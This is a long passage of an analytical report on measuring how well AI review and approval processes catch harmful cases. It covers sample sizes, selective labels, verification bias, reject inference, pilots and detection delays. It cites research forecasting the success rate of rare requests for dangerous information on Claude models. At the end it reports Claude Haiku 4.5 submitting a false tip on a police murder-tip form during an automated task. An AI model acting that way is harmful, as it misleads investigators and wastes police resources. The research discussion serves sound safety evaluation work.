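The second and fourth rows have almost the same number of harms, although one has ten times as many cases as the other. The trial needs about 70 harms in total to show that review halves the harm rate. At 450 cases a year, collecting them would take 21 years if the unreviewed harm rate is 1%, and 209 years if it is 0.1%.

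Small benefits take many more cases to detect. According to *Determining the sample size in a clinical trial*, a study that needs 1,000 patients per group to detect a difference of 4.8 percentage points needs 4,000 per group to detect one of 2.4. A review that prevents only a quarter of harms could still be well worth having, but a single company would need almost a century to demonstrate that benefit.

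The 1% trial also raises an ethical problem, because the organisation would have to accept in advance the 47 harms expected in the group without review. That would be indefensible if the harms were deaths, but it may be reasonable for minor harms, especially if the organisation doesn't have enough reviewers for every case anyway.

### The base rate is a guess

All the review counts above depend on a base rate that someone has to guess. Suppose experts review all 450 cases from one year and find four harmful ones. The 95% confidence interval for the base rate runs from 0.24% to 2.3%, so collecting 139 harmful cases could take anywhere from about 6,000 to 57,000 reviews.

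The number of reviews needed to find enough harmful cases is hardest to predict for the most serious harms. Kaur notes that the base rates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms from AI are disputed and mostly unmeasured. An organisation should therefore plan to stop reviewing when it has enough harmful cases, and treat any estimated number of reviews or end date as a forecast.

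### Cases that resemble each other

The formulas also assume that each harmful case is a separate test of the process. But one reviewer may handle ten of the cases, or one product team may submit ten versions of the same tool. If the reviewer doesn't understand a certain kind of attack, the process may miss all ten for the same reason.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation $\rho$. It is 0 if cases in the same group are no more alike than cases from different groups, and 1 if they all have the same result. With groups of $m$ cases, the design effect is

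$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

and it is the factor by which the sample has to grow. In one of Kaur's examples, groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 1.9. The 139 harmful cases then become 264, and the 31 years become 59.

The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and values from real AI evaluations vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied a mathematics test built from templates, each with many versions that differ in details such as the numbers. The correlation within a template was 0.74. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across repeated draws of 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when each draw took ten problems from each of ten templates. On a programming test whose tasks came from 12 software projects, the correlation within a project was only 0.037.

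If harmful cases come in groups of ten, the lower value would raise the requirement from 139 to about 185, and the higher value to more than 1,000. Cases that a process decides by precedent are probably closer to the mathematics templates. Cases that merely come from the same division may be closer to the software projects.

An organisation with one review panel can't tell from its own record how much its results depend on who is on the panel. Qiu had the same problem when all the tasks came from a single project, because there was no other project to compare it with. Qiu estimated the missing information from other systems' results on the same test. Data from ten earlier systems predicted the extra spread for a typical new system to within about 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. The prediction was less reliable for any particular system, because the correlation varied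 about tenfold among systems.

### One case can matter more than the rest

A catch rate weights every harmful case equally. Suppose 99 harmful cases would each cause \$10,000 of damage and one would cause \$100 million. A process that catches the 99 and misses the one has a 99% catch rate but prevents less than 1% of the damage.

It is better to measure catastrophic cases separately than to weight all cases by damage, because weighting would make the result depend almost entirely on one case. But catastrophic cases then need their own sample. If one case in 10,000 is catastrophic, collecting 139 of them takes 1.39 million reviews, or about 3,100 years at Microsoft's volume.

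An organisation should also demand stronger evidence when a miss would do more harm. In Kaur's analysis, a regulator starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator should therefore approve the model only once the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of safety. If an unsafe model causes harm in 1% of trials and a safe one in 0.5%, reaching those odds takes 915 trials in a row without harm. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes 92,097. Pass marks also rise, though less steeply. Allowing a 1% chance of error instead of 5% raises the 29-case test for "above 90%" to 44 cases.

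### Pooling records across organisations

At a 1% base rate, one organisation needs 31 years to see 139 harmful cases, but 31 organisations of the same size would together see that many in one year. Adding up their records would be misleading because some organisations review harmful cases better than others. A hierarchical model combines the records while allowing for those differences.

The model assumes that each organisation has its own catch rate and that all these rates come from a shared distribution, such as Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$). The data from all the organisations determine $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If organisation $i$ caught $k_i$ of its $h_i$ harmful cases, its estimated catch rate is

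$$\frac{\alpha + k_i}{\alpha + \beta + h_i}$$

Suppose a Beta(18, 2) distribution fits the pooled records. The average catch rate is then 90%, and 95% of organisations have rates between 74% and 99%. A company that caught three of five harmful cases has a raw catch rate of 60%, but its estimated rate under the model is 84%, because five cases are weak evidence that its true rate is so far below average. A company that caught 60 of 100 has the same raw rate but an estimated rate of 65%.

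AI researchers already use such models for tests with few data points. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies one to repeated tests of a single AI system, with each question's success rate drawn from a shared distribution. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar model to make scores more stable on tasks with only a few questions. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, has built a hierarchical framework for evaluations with small samples and many layers. The method is easy to apply to approval decisions, with organisations in place of questions or tasks.

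Pooling estimates the average organisation's catch rate much more precisely than any particular organisation's. With the variation in this example, a year of data from about 36 organisations would be enough to measure the average catch rate to within 5 points. But the 84% estimate for the company with five harmful cases would still have a margin of error of roughly 14 points.

A shared count of an approval process's catches and misses would also replace some guesswork, because no company would have to choose its own prior. In *The First Positive*, Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) tried several priors for a newborn screening test that had flagged a healthy baby. From the same test results, their estimates of the false-positive rate ranged from 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 30,000, depending on the prior. They suggested that testing centres keep a shared, up-to-date count of false positives for doctors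 to use.

Pooling mainly assumes that we have no reason, before seeing the records, to expect one organisation to do better than another. This assumption fails if one reviews medical devices and another reviews chatbots, unless the model includes that difference. It also fails if companies with embarrassing records don't take part. Other organisations' good results raise the estimate for a weak process with few cases, as they did for the company with three catches out of five, so a regulator shouldn't clear such a process on the pooled estimate alone.

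The organisations also have to define harm in the same way. Medical testing shows the problem when definitions differ. People who lack enough of an enzyme called G6PD can develop severe anaemia from certain malaria drugs, so doctors need to test for the deficiency. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria* (Domingo, Satyagraha and colleagues, 2013) reports almost as many definitions of normal enzyme activity as there were published evaluations of the tests. Studies also used different cutoffs for deficiency. These differences made it hard to compare the tests' reported sensitivity.

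AI companies would have the same difficulty if some defined harm loosely and others strictly. The model would treat the difference in definitions as a difference between reviewers, and more data would only make the wrong answer look more precise. Before pooling their data, the companies would need a shared written definition and some cases that every organisation classifies independently.

### Methods for rare events in AI models

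Researchers who test AI models can estimate the rate of rare failures without waiting for them to occur by chance. With simple counting, the number of samples needed is about 100 divided by the failure rate, according to *SCARCE* (2026), so a one-in-a-million failure takes 100 million samples. Staged simulation needs far fewer samples. The researcher finds the tenth of outputs closest to failure, generates more like them, finds the tenth of those closest to failure, and continues. Six stages reach one in a million, which takes around 6,000 samples at an illustrative 1,000 per stage.

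Dorman, Gillman and colleagues used another method, importance sampling, in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026). They changed how a small story-writing model generates text so that unusual outputs, such as very hard-to-read stories, came up more often. They then weighted each output by how much less likely it was under the original model. If the change makes an output 1,000 times as common, each appearance counts as one thousandth. The method still needs a way to find the rare outputs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that some techniques depend on examples of the failure, which can be hard to collect because the failure is rare.

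Both methods need a system that can produce thousands of outputs on demand. A review panel can't do that, and its members would remember a case they had already seen. But the methods can help measure how often the AI system under review fails, and therefore whether the case was harmful. They may also work on automated parts of a gate, such as the software Microsoft uses to sort its generative AI products by risk.

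Recording more than a yes or no is the idea most likely to carry over to human reviewers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested requests for dangerous information on Anthropic's Claude models and measured the probability that each request would succeed, rather than only whether it did. A request that fails every time in a small test may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of working. The researchers took the ten highest scores in each test, fitted a line to how they grew with the number of requests, and extended it to much larger numbers of requests.

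The method used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to tell whether a danger is remote or likely, but far too rough to tell a 90% catch rate from 80%. The method also assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones and depends heavily on those ten scores.

Reviewers could likewise give each case a probability of harm before they vote. A harmful case that the panel blocked by four votes to three is a near miss, which a simple count of catches would not show. Several near misses would be a warning long before the panel had reviewed 139 harmful cases. But reviewers' scores may not follow as regular a pattern as a model's probabilities, so an organisation would have to check them against real outcomes before using them to forecast misses.

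## Why the outcomes of blocked cases stay unknown

An organisation can check its reviewers' judgement only against known outcomes, and it learns outcomes only for the cases it approves. If reviewers block a product, nobody uses it, so nobody finds out whether it would have hurt anyone. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty in a study of bail. A court sees whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases them, so the judge's decisions determine which cases get a "label", or recorded outcome.

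D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes running into this problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. The company could check whether borrowers approved by its loan officers had repaid, including those a proposed AI system would have turned away. It couldn't do this for applicants the system would have approved but the officers had rejected, because they never received loans. The records of an AI approval process have the same gap. They can show whether stricter rules would have stopped the harmful cases that got through, but not whether looser rules would have been safe.

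### 50 blocked cases

Suppose a process blocks 50 of 450 submissions, and two of the 400 it approves turn out to be harmful. If $C$ of the 50 blocked cases are harmful, the catch rate is $C/(C+2)$.

| Harmful cases among the 50 blocked | Catch rate | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 71% | 1.6% |
| 18 | 90% | 4.4% |
| 50 | 96% | 11.6% |

The range from 0% to 96% is a worst-case bound, which assumes nothing about how the 50 blocked cases would have turned out. The economist Charles Manski developed this type of calculation for data with missing outcomes. Unlike a confidence interval, the range doesn't shrink as data accumulate. Ten years at the same rates would bring 4,500 submissions, 500 blocked cases and 20 known misses, and the catch rate would still be somewhere between 0% and 96%.

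An organisation can narrow the range by making an assumption. If its reviewers do at least as well as chance, blocked cases are at least as likely to be harmful as approved ones, and the catch rate is at least 11%, the share of cases they block. Credit researchers make a similar assumption. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) assumes that rejected applicants are worse risks than accepted ones, which is true if the lender's scoring beats random choice. If outside experts could establish that no more than ten of the 50 blocked cases were harmful, the catch rate would be at most 83%. Anyone who publishes the narrower range should also publish the assumption it depends on.

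The missing outcomes also matter for regulation, because the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be too high, for example if the people a judge denied bail would not have reoffended. A company could document its accuracy in good faith and still leave out the cases with unknown outcomes, which are the ones a regulator most needs to know about.

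### Cases that change, disappear or avoid the review

The example is simpler than a real process because every case either goes ahead as submitted or stops. Copilot Health, a part of Microsoft's assistant that answers medical questions, went ahead with changes. According to Microsoft, its Sensitive Uses review identified two main risks. The assistant might rely on poor sources, or it might answer without asking for details the user had left out, such as a recent long flight before a pain in the calf. The team added a framework for choosing credible sources and designed the assistant to ask follow-up questions. No patient will use the version without those changes, so nobody will observe how much harm the changes prevented.

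If a process changes cases instead of refusing them, outsiders who see no refusals may conclude that the reviewers approve everything. Suppose such a process refuses none of its 450 cases, changes 200 of them, and has two known misses. Anywhere from 0 to 200 of those changes could be catches, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 0% to 99%.

Changed cases have an advantage over blocked ones because a working product often exists both with and without the change. Before releasing its image generator MAI-Image-1, Microsoft tested the raw model, found that it could produce a limited set of harmful images, and then tested it again with safety filters on. Reviewers could ask for the same pair of tests whenever they require a change. The tests wouldn't show what real users would have done with the original, but they would separate changes that fix a demonstrable fault from changes that merely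 sound prudent. Reviewers could also write down, before asking for anything, whether they would have approved the case as it stood.

Some blocked cases are only delayed. In its entry in the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, an OECD disclosure scheme, Microsoft commits that if it finds a risk in a frontier model that it can't sufficiently reduce, it will pause the model until safety methods improve. If the model comes back a year later with better safeguards and causes no harm, its record still won't be enough to tell whether the pause was necessary.

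Teams also drop some proposals because they know a review is coming. We can compare two hypothetical processes, each at a company whose staff come up with ten harmful ideas a year.

| | Review with no deterrent effect | Review that deters most harmful ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful ideas | 10 | 10 |
| Dropped before submission | 0 | 8 |
| Caught | 8 | 1 |
| Missed | 2 | 1 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 50% |
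| Share of harmful ideas stopped | 80% | 90% |

The second process prevents more harm, but it catches only one harmful case a year, so whoever sets the budget will probably question whether the reviewers do enough. A useless process at a company with few harmful ideas would have a similar record, so reviewers who say they deter harmful ideas need evidence. Microsoft's Emerging Technologies programme, which started in 2025, gives teams early guidance on new capabilities such as agents that operate a computer. A log of ideas that teams dropped or redesigned after such guidance would be some evidence of deterrence. The log should include harmless ideas too, because a slow or unpredictable review also deters useful products, and those losses are just as hard to see.

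Deterrence can also lead teams to avoid the review rather than drop the idea. Microsoft's newer rules for other firms' AI applications require teams to record each deployment in an internal registry. Comparing that registry with the list of reviewed cases would reveal some deployments that skipped a required review. It would miss teams that skipped both the registry and the review, and teams that described their product so blandly that it didn't trigger a review.

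### Unverified patients

Medical researchers have the reverse problem. A man usually has a biopsy for prostate cancer only if his blood level of prostate-specific antigen is high, so doctors learn much less about men with low results. Researchers call the resulting error verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only the positive results makes a test's sensitivity look too high, because the cases of disease it missed aren't counted. In an approval process, the known outcomes are those of the negatives, which are the approved cases. A catch rate calculated only from cases with known outcomes would always be 0%, because every harmful case among them was approved.

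Verification bias is common even in studies by people trained to avoid it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review in which 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals had this bias. In another review, 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary disease had it.

Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, which applies it to several prostate screening tests at once, describes the basic step. Researchers take the share of verified patients who have the disease and apply it to the unverified patients with the same test result. Suppose 1,000 men take a blood test:

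| Test result | Men | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| Low | 900 | 90 | 9 | 90 |

Among the men who had a biopsy, the test caught 40 of 49 cancers, or 82%. After the correction, it caught an estimated 50 of 140, or 36%. The correction assumes that the men who had a biopsy are typical of others with the same result. If doctors chose the 90 men with low results because they had symptoms, the estimate of 90 missed cancers is too high and the test catches more than 36% of cancers.

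An approval process has no verified blocked cases, so to use this method it would first have to establish the truth about some of them, say ten of the 50, chosen at random. If one of the ten were harmful, that would scale up to five of the 50, and with two known misses the estimated catch rate would be 71%. The estimate would be 0% if none were harmful and 83% if two were. A single case can therefore make the process look fairly good instead of useless. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports simulations in which such corrections fail when a test has few false negatives, as this process does.

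A second mistake is to judge blocked and approved cases by different standards. In a study of lung scans for blood clots, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, but only 57 of them had the definitive X-ray examination. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether a clot showed up later. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that using a better standard for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look more accurate in both directions. An organisation might similarly ask experts whether its blocked cases were dangerous but wait for complaints about its approved ones. Experts can imagine harm in almost any blocked product, while many real harms never lead to a complaint, so the organisation would overestimate its catch rate.

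### Rejected borrowers

Lenders have techniques, called reject inference, for guessing whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main ones. The simplest trains a model on accepted borrowers, applies it to rejected applicants, and labels everyone above some risk score as a defaulter. Another, parcelling, sorts rejected applicants into bands by score and assumes that each band would default more often than accepted borrowers with the same scores, by a margin the analyst has to choose. A third gives extra weight to accepted borrowers who resemble the rejected applicants.

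Several of these techniques assume that the lender's decisions depended only on information in the data, an assumption statisticians call "missing at random". It fails if, for example, a bank employee turns down an applicant because of a court judgment that isn't among the scoring model's inputs. Approval panels constantly act on information that is mostly left out of the file, such as how confident the engineers sound when the panel questions the product team.

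Even complete files wouldn't always be enough. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections often fail even when there is no hidden information, because past decisions can leave whole types of case without outcomes. If a company always refuses live facial recognition for police, it has no approved examples to weight more heavily. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling such gaps by relying on experts' decisions where they are consistent. That may help train a prediction model, but using it to test the reviewers would be circular, because it treats their unanimous refusals as correct.

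The German lender Kreditech found out how applicants it would normally reject would repay by lending to some of them. Of 59,593 applications for small consumer loans, its usual rules accepted 39,579 and rejected 18,047. The remaining 1,967 applicants got loans without any scoring, and *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* reports that they defaulted 1.7 times as often as the accepted borrowers.

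If those borrowers were typical of all applicants, that ratio is enough to calculate the catch rate. The usual rules accepted about 69% of applicants, who would account for about 69 of every 170 defaults if the firm lent to everyone. The rules therefore stopped about 60% of would-be defaulters while rejecting 31% of applicants. Rejected applicants would have defaulted a little over three times as often as accepted ones.

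Kozodoi and colleagues also had a sample of randomly approved loans, which they used to test the modelling techniques against real outcomes. They concluded that reject inference is difficult and has "modest potential" to improve credit scoring. They found that testing the techniques only on previously accepted borrowers gives misleading results. Even with tens of thousands of loans and a numerical score for every applicant, modelling was a weak substitute for approving loans and seeing whether they were repaid. A panel with two known harms has almost no data to train such a model.

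### Strict and lenient reviewers

Courts offer another source of information, because some judges release more people than others. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this variation in a method called contraction. Suppose judges receive cases at random, and the most lenient one releases 90 of 100 defendants. To estimate how an algorithm would do if it released only 70, researchers have it pick the 20 riskiest of those 90 and treat those 20 as detained. They then count how many of the other 70 failed to return to court. The lenient judge released all 70, so their outcomes are known, and researchers can compare the count with that of a judge who actually released 70 of 100. Kleinberg and colleagues' 2018 bail study also compared judges with an algorithm at matching release rates.

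The method needs many decision-makers, random assignment, and a way to rank cases by risk. It can't estimate outcomes at release rates above the most lenient judge's. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review has one standing team. Splitting it into three panels and assigning cases at random would give each panel 150 cases a year. At a 1% base rate, an average of 1.5 of those would be harmful, so even the most lenient panel would have almost no harms to count.

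Another approach is to plot each reviewer's misses against the share of cases they approve, then extend the line to a reviewer who approves everything. The result would be the base rate, and the catch rates would follow from it. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* contains an example that shows how badly this can go. Three judges each decide 1,000 lawsuits, in which 600 defendants were negligent and 400 were careful. Translated into approvals, the figures are:

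| Reviewer | Harmful cases blocked, of 600 | Harmless cases blocked, of 400 | Share of all cases approved | Misses as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 570 | 20 | 41% | 3% |
| 2 | 420 | 120 | 46% | 18% |
| 3 | 330 | 180 | 49% | 27% |

The three points lie exactly on a straight line, with each extra percentage point of approvals adding three points of misses. Extending the line to 100% approval gives a base rate of 180%, when the true one is 60%. The estimate is wrong, despite a fit that would reassure most analysts, because the method assumes that reviewers differ only in how strict they are. The first reviewer, who blocks the most cases, is also much better at telling harmful ones from harmless ones. Someone would notice the mistake here because a base rate can't exceed 100%, but a smaller difference in skill would produce a wrong answer that looked reasonable.

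*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) works out when differences between decision-makers would reveal exact error rates and calls the necessary assumptions overly strong.

If a process blocks every case above a fixed risk score, evaluators don't need several reviewers to estimate the outcomes of blocked cases near the cut-off. They could assume that cases just above it would have turned out like the approved cases just below it. This doesn't help with cases far above the cut-off. With 450 submissions a year, there may be only a dozen or two near the cut-off, and most years none of them would cause harm.

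### Approving some blocked cases at random

Kreditech's approach would also be the most direct for an AI gate. Reviewers would mark some of the cases they intend to block as borderline, and a randomly chosen share of those would go ahead.

Approving some borderline cases by lottery would narrow the range for the catch rate only slightly. Suppose 20 of the 50 blocked cases are borderline, and the lottery lets ten of them go ahead. If none of the ten causes harm, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate for borderline cases is 26%, so about three of the other ten could still be harmful. The lottery gives no information about the 30 clear refusals. The catch rate could still be as low as 0% or as high as 94%, compared with an upper limit of 96% before the experiment. The lottery is more useful for deciding whether reviewers should be a little more lenient, because borderline cases are the ones that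 a more lenient panel would approve.

Such a lottery is defensible if the worst plausible harm is minor and reversible, the reviewers are divided, and the people who bear the risk know about it and can opt out. An internal tool that summarises meetings might meet these conditions. The organisation should watch the released cases closely and be able to withdraw them quickly.

Releasing some blocked cases by lottery isn't defensible if a case could kill someone, take away their liberty or help somebody build a weapon, or if the law forbids the use. For child safety, Microsoft instead made the filters on MAI-Image-1 more sensitive and accepted that they would block some harmless images. Consent is also a problem. Kreditech lost its own money when borrowers defaulted, although a bad loan hurts the borrower too. When a company releases a risky AI product, it gains the information, but the harm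 may fall on its users or on people who have never heard of the product. The company would also find it hard to explain the lottery after an accident if its own reviewers had voted to block the release.

Wrongful refusals also do harm, and D'Amour points out that they can affect different people than wrongful approvals do. A lender loses money on loans that go bad, while creditworthy applicants are harmed by refusals that nobody records as mistakes. This is a good reason to investigate refusals, but when the risks are serious, the investigation must not expose anyone to the product.

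### Randomising the review instead

An organisation can avoid most of these objections by randomising how thoroughly it reviews cases. Every case would get at least the usual review, and a random half would get a deeper one.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial with this structure in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether to release arrested people on a promise to return or require them to deposit cash bail first. In a random subset of hearings, the judge also saw a computer-generated risk assessment with a recommendation. The interim data cover 1,891 hearings. Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but didn't significantly improve the accuracy of the decisions.

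The researchers could conclude this without knowing what people held on cash bail would have done if released without it. Because the assignment was random, both groups contain the same share $h$ of harmful cases on average. If $M_0$ and $M_1$ are the shares of cases that the usual review and the deeper review miss, then the shares they catch are $h - M_0$ and $h - M_1$, and the difference is

$$(h - M_1) - (h - M_0) = M_0 - M_1$$

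The unknown $h$ cancels out, and the organisation can observe both kinds of miss. The same argument works for false alarms, because each extra harmless case that one group blocks leaves that group with one fewer correct approval.

This trial can't measure either review's own catch rate. Suppose that in 10,000 cases the usual review misses 60 harmful ones and the deeper review misses 20, so the deeper review catches 40 more. The catch rates are 0% and 67% if there were 60 harmful cases in total, but 70% and 90% if there were 200. The difference may be all that matters for deciding whether deeper reviews are worth the money. But the trial needs as many cases as the one described earlier, which compared review with no review, so a company with 450 submissions a year would wait decades for a clear result.

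The method also requires that the extra review affect outcomes only through the decision. In Dane County, that meant the arrested person wasn't supposed to know whether the judge had seen the assessment. A product team that has spent three weeks answering difficult questions will know it received the extra review, and it may improve the product before anyone votes. The trial would still measure whether deeper review reduces harm, but it could not separate the effect of better decisions from the effect of better products.

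Existing records can help a company compare its reviewers with an automated rule that might replace them. Suppose the company runs the rule on the 450 old cases. D'Amour shows, using a result from Ben-Michael and colleagues, that the difference in total errors is uncertain only because of cases that the reviewers blocked and the rule would approve. If there are ten of those, each could be a new miss or a corrected false alarm. The difference is then uncertain by ten errors in either direction, a range of 20 errors, or 4.4 percentage points, which is far narrower than the 0% to 96% range for the catch rate. If the rule blocks every case the reviewers blocked, the difference is known exactly.

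Liu and colleagues go further for algorithms applied to two groups of people. If the data show that the current algorithm is not among the best available compromises between accuracy and fairness, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. An organisation might therefore be able to prove that its process needs replacing without learning its catch rate.

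### Limited pilots

Reviewers can choose a pilot instead of blocking a case or releasing it to everyone. Microsoft offered Copilot Cowork to participants in its early-access programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. The company released Copilot Health first to selected American adults, and its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 first to a small group of customers. A pilot with informed volunteers could reveal the outcome of a case that reviewers would otherwise block, while limiting the damage. Some tools could run in the background, producing answers that staff compare with their own but never act on.

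Pilots reveal common problems much better than rare ones. If 1,000 people try a product and none comes to harm, the harm rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the 95% upper bound given by the rule of three), or 3,000 people among a million users. Volunteers may also be more careful or more expert than later users, and companies usually run pilots with the required safeguards already in place. A good result then supports releasing the changed product, but it is little evidence of whether the original was harmful and the review was right to block it.

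## How long harm takes to show, and what changes meanwhile

An organisation can learn the outcomes of the cases it approves only after a wait. The detection delay is the time between an approval and the moment someone records a resulting harm and traces it to the case. This usually consists of several successive delays. Customers may take months to start using a product, the harm may take longer to happen, the person harmed may not notice at once, and whoever handles the complaint still has to connect it to a particular approval.

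The outcome of a case with no recorded harm is unknown until any harm has had time to show. Statisticians call such a case censored. If a company approved a product last month and nobody has complained, it has evidence about only one month of use, and recording the case as harmless would be a guess about later months.

### A clean year, counted too early

Suppose a process approves 450 cases evenly over a year, and half of all harms surface within two years of approval. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a harm that hasn't surfaced yet is equally likely to surface in any given month. At the end of the year, the oldest cases have had twelve months to go wrong and the newest only a day. Averaging over the year gives the share of harms visible $t$ years after the year ends:

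$$V(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda}}{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 2}{2} \approx 0.347$$

Only about 15% of the year's harms are visible on its last day, and about 70% three years later.

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety when harms take time to show. Suppose an approved case has a chance $p$ of ever causing a recorded harm, and $V$ is the chance that such a harm would have been recorded by now. The chance that the case has a recorded harm so far is then only $pV$. If none of $n$ cases has one, the rule of three gives an upper bound on $p$ of about $3/(nV)$ instead of $3/n$, as if the organisation had reviewed only $nV$ cases.

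| Time since the year ended | Share of harms visible | Equivalent cases with known outcomes | 95% upper bound on the harm rate | Upper bound if people report and trace only 30% of harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 70 | 4.3% | 14% |
| 1 year | 40% | 181 | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| 3 years | 70% | 316 | 0.95% | 3.2% |
| 10 years | 97% | 438 | 0.68% | 2.3% |

The earlier bound of 0.66% for 450 clean cases holds only if every harm is already visible. On the last day of the year, when some harms may not have appeared yet, the same record is consistent with a harm rate as high as 4.3%.

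The last column covers harms that nobody reports or traces. If half of the people harmed report the harm, and the company connects 60% of those reports to the right case, it will eventually learn of 30% of harms. Waiting longer won't reveal the other 70%, so even after decades without a recorded harm, the bound would still be 2.2%.

Delay also undermines the sequential test described earlier, which would accept the lower harm rate after 366 clean cases. Under these assumptions, only 13% of harms would be visible by then. A process with the intolerable harm rate of 1% would have at least a 62% chance of passing, although the test was designed to limit that chance to 5%. The organisation should count a case as clean only after a fixed period of follow-up.

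The company also has to estimate the delay, and it will underestimate it if its records cover only a short period. At the end of the first year, every harm on record surfaced in under a year, because no case is older than that. The median delay among those harms would be about three months, even though the true median is two years. If the company used the three-month figure, it would think it had already seen 66% of the harms from that year's cases. To avoid this, it has to follow one group of old cases for several years or use an estimate from a field that has done so.

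### Drugs and medical devices

Medical regulators keep dated public records of approvals and of later safety problems. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) and safety communications from the Food and Drug Administration. At least one such event occurred for 71 of the drugs, or 32%, and the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. If harms from AI products took as long to appear, an organisation would see 8% of the harms from the products it approved in a given year by the end of that year, and 44% three years later.

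The delay depends partly on what researchers count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on preliminary evidence, between 2011 and 2020. It counts ordinary new warnings as safety actions, along with more serious steps. Of the 52 drugs, 36 (69%) had a safety action, and the first came after a median of 2.2 years. Ordinary new warnings were added for 33 drugs, while only six received a new boxed warning and two left the market for safety reasons. The drugs were different too, so the definition doesn't explain the whole gap.

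None of these figures is a miss rate, because a regulator can be right to approve a drug that later needs a stronger warning, as long as the drug's benefits still outweigh its risks.

AI-enabled medical devices are a closer comparison. Nearly all of them reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which clears devices similar to ones already on sale and doesn't require testing on new patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared devices to the FDA's recall database. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some several times, for 182 recall events in total. Forty-three percent of the events came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the 182 events.

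The 6.3% is too low as a forecast because many of the devices were new. Lee and colleagues corrected for this with a Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard method for censored data. It calculates the chance of avoiding recall in each period, using only the devices that researchers could still observe, then multiplies those chances. Suppose 50 devices have been on sale for one year and another 50 for two. Manufacturers recall four of the 100 in their first year, so 96% avoid recall in that year. Two of those four are older devices, which leaves 48 on the market for a second year. Manufacturers then recall three of the 48, so 93.75% avoid recall in the second year. The chance of avoiding recall for two years is $0.96 \times 0.9375 = 90\%$, so the estimated two-year recall rate is 10%, although manufacturers have recalled only seven of the 100 devices.

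The method gives recall rates for the real devices of 3.4% within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. A hospital that judged a group of newly cleared devices after one year would see about 41% of the recalls expected within five years. Lee and colleagues warn that follow-up was limited for devices cleared after 2022, so the figures for later years are based on older devices.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) had been recalled by the end of August 2024. The median time from approval to recall was 458 days, and the middle half of the recalls took between 263 and 1,092 days. The median covers only recalls that had already happened, so the typical delay is probably longer. Ren and colleagues took their devices and recalls from Windecker, Baj and colleagues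 (2025), *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, so the two papers are one set of evidence. The 950 devices come from the same FDA list and must overlap heavily with the 903.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because manufacturers can recall a device before it hurts anyone, and a device can injure patients for years without being recalled.

### Two delays at Anthropic

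No comparable follow-up exists for AI products in general, but a few incidents have published dates. On 18 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a killing.

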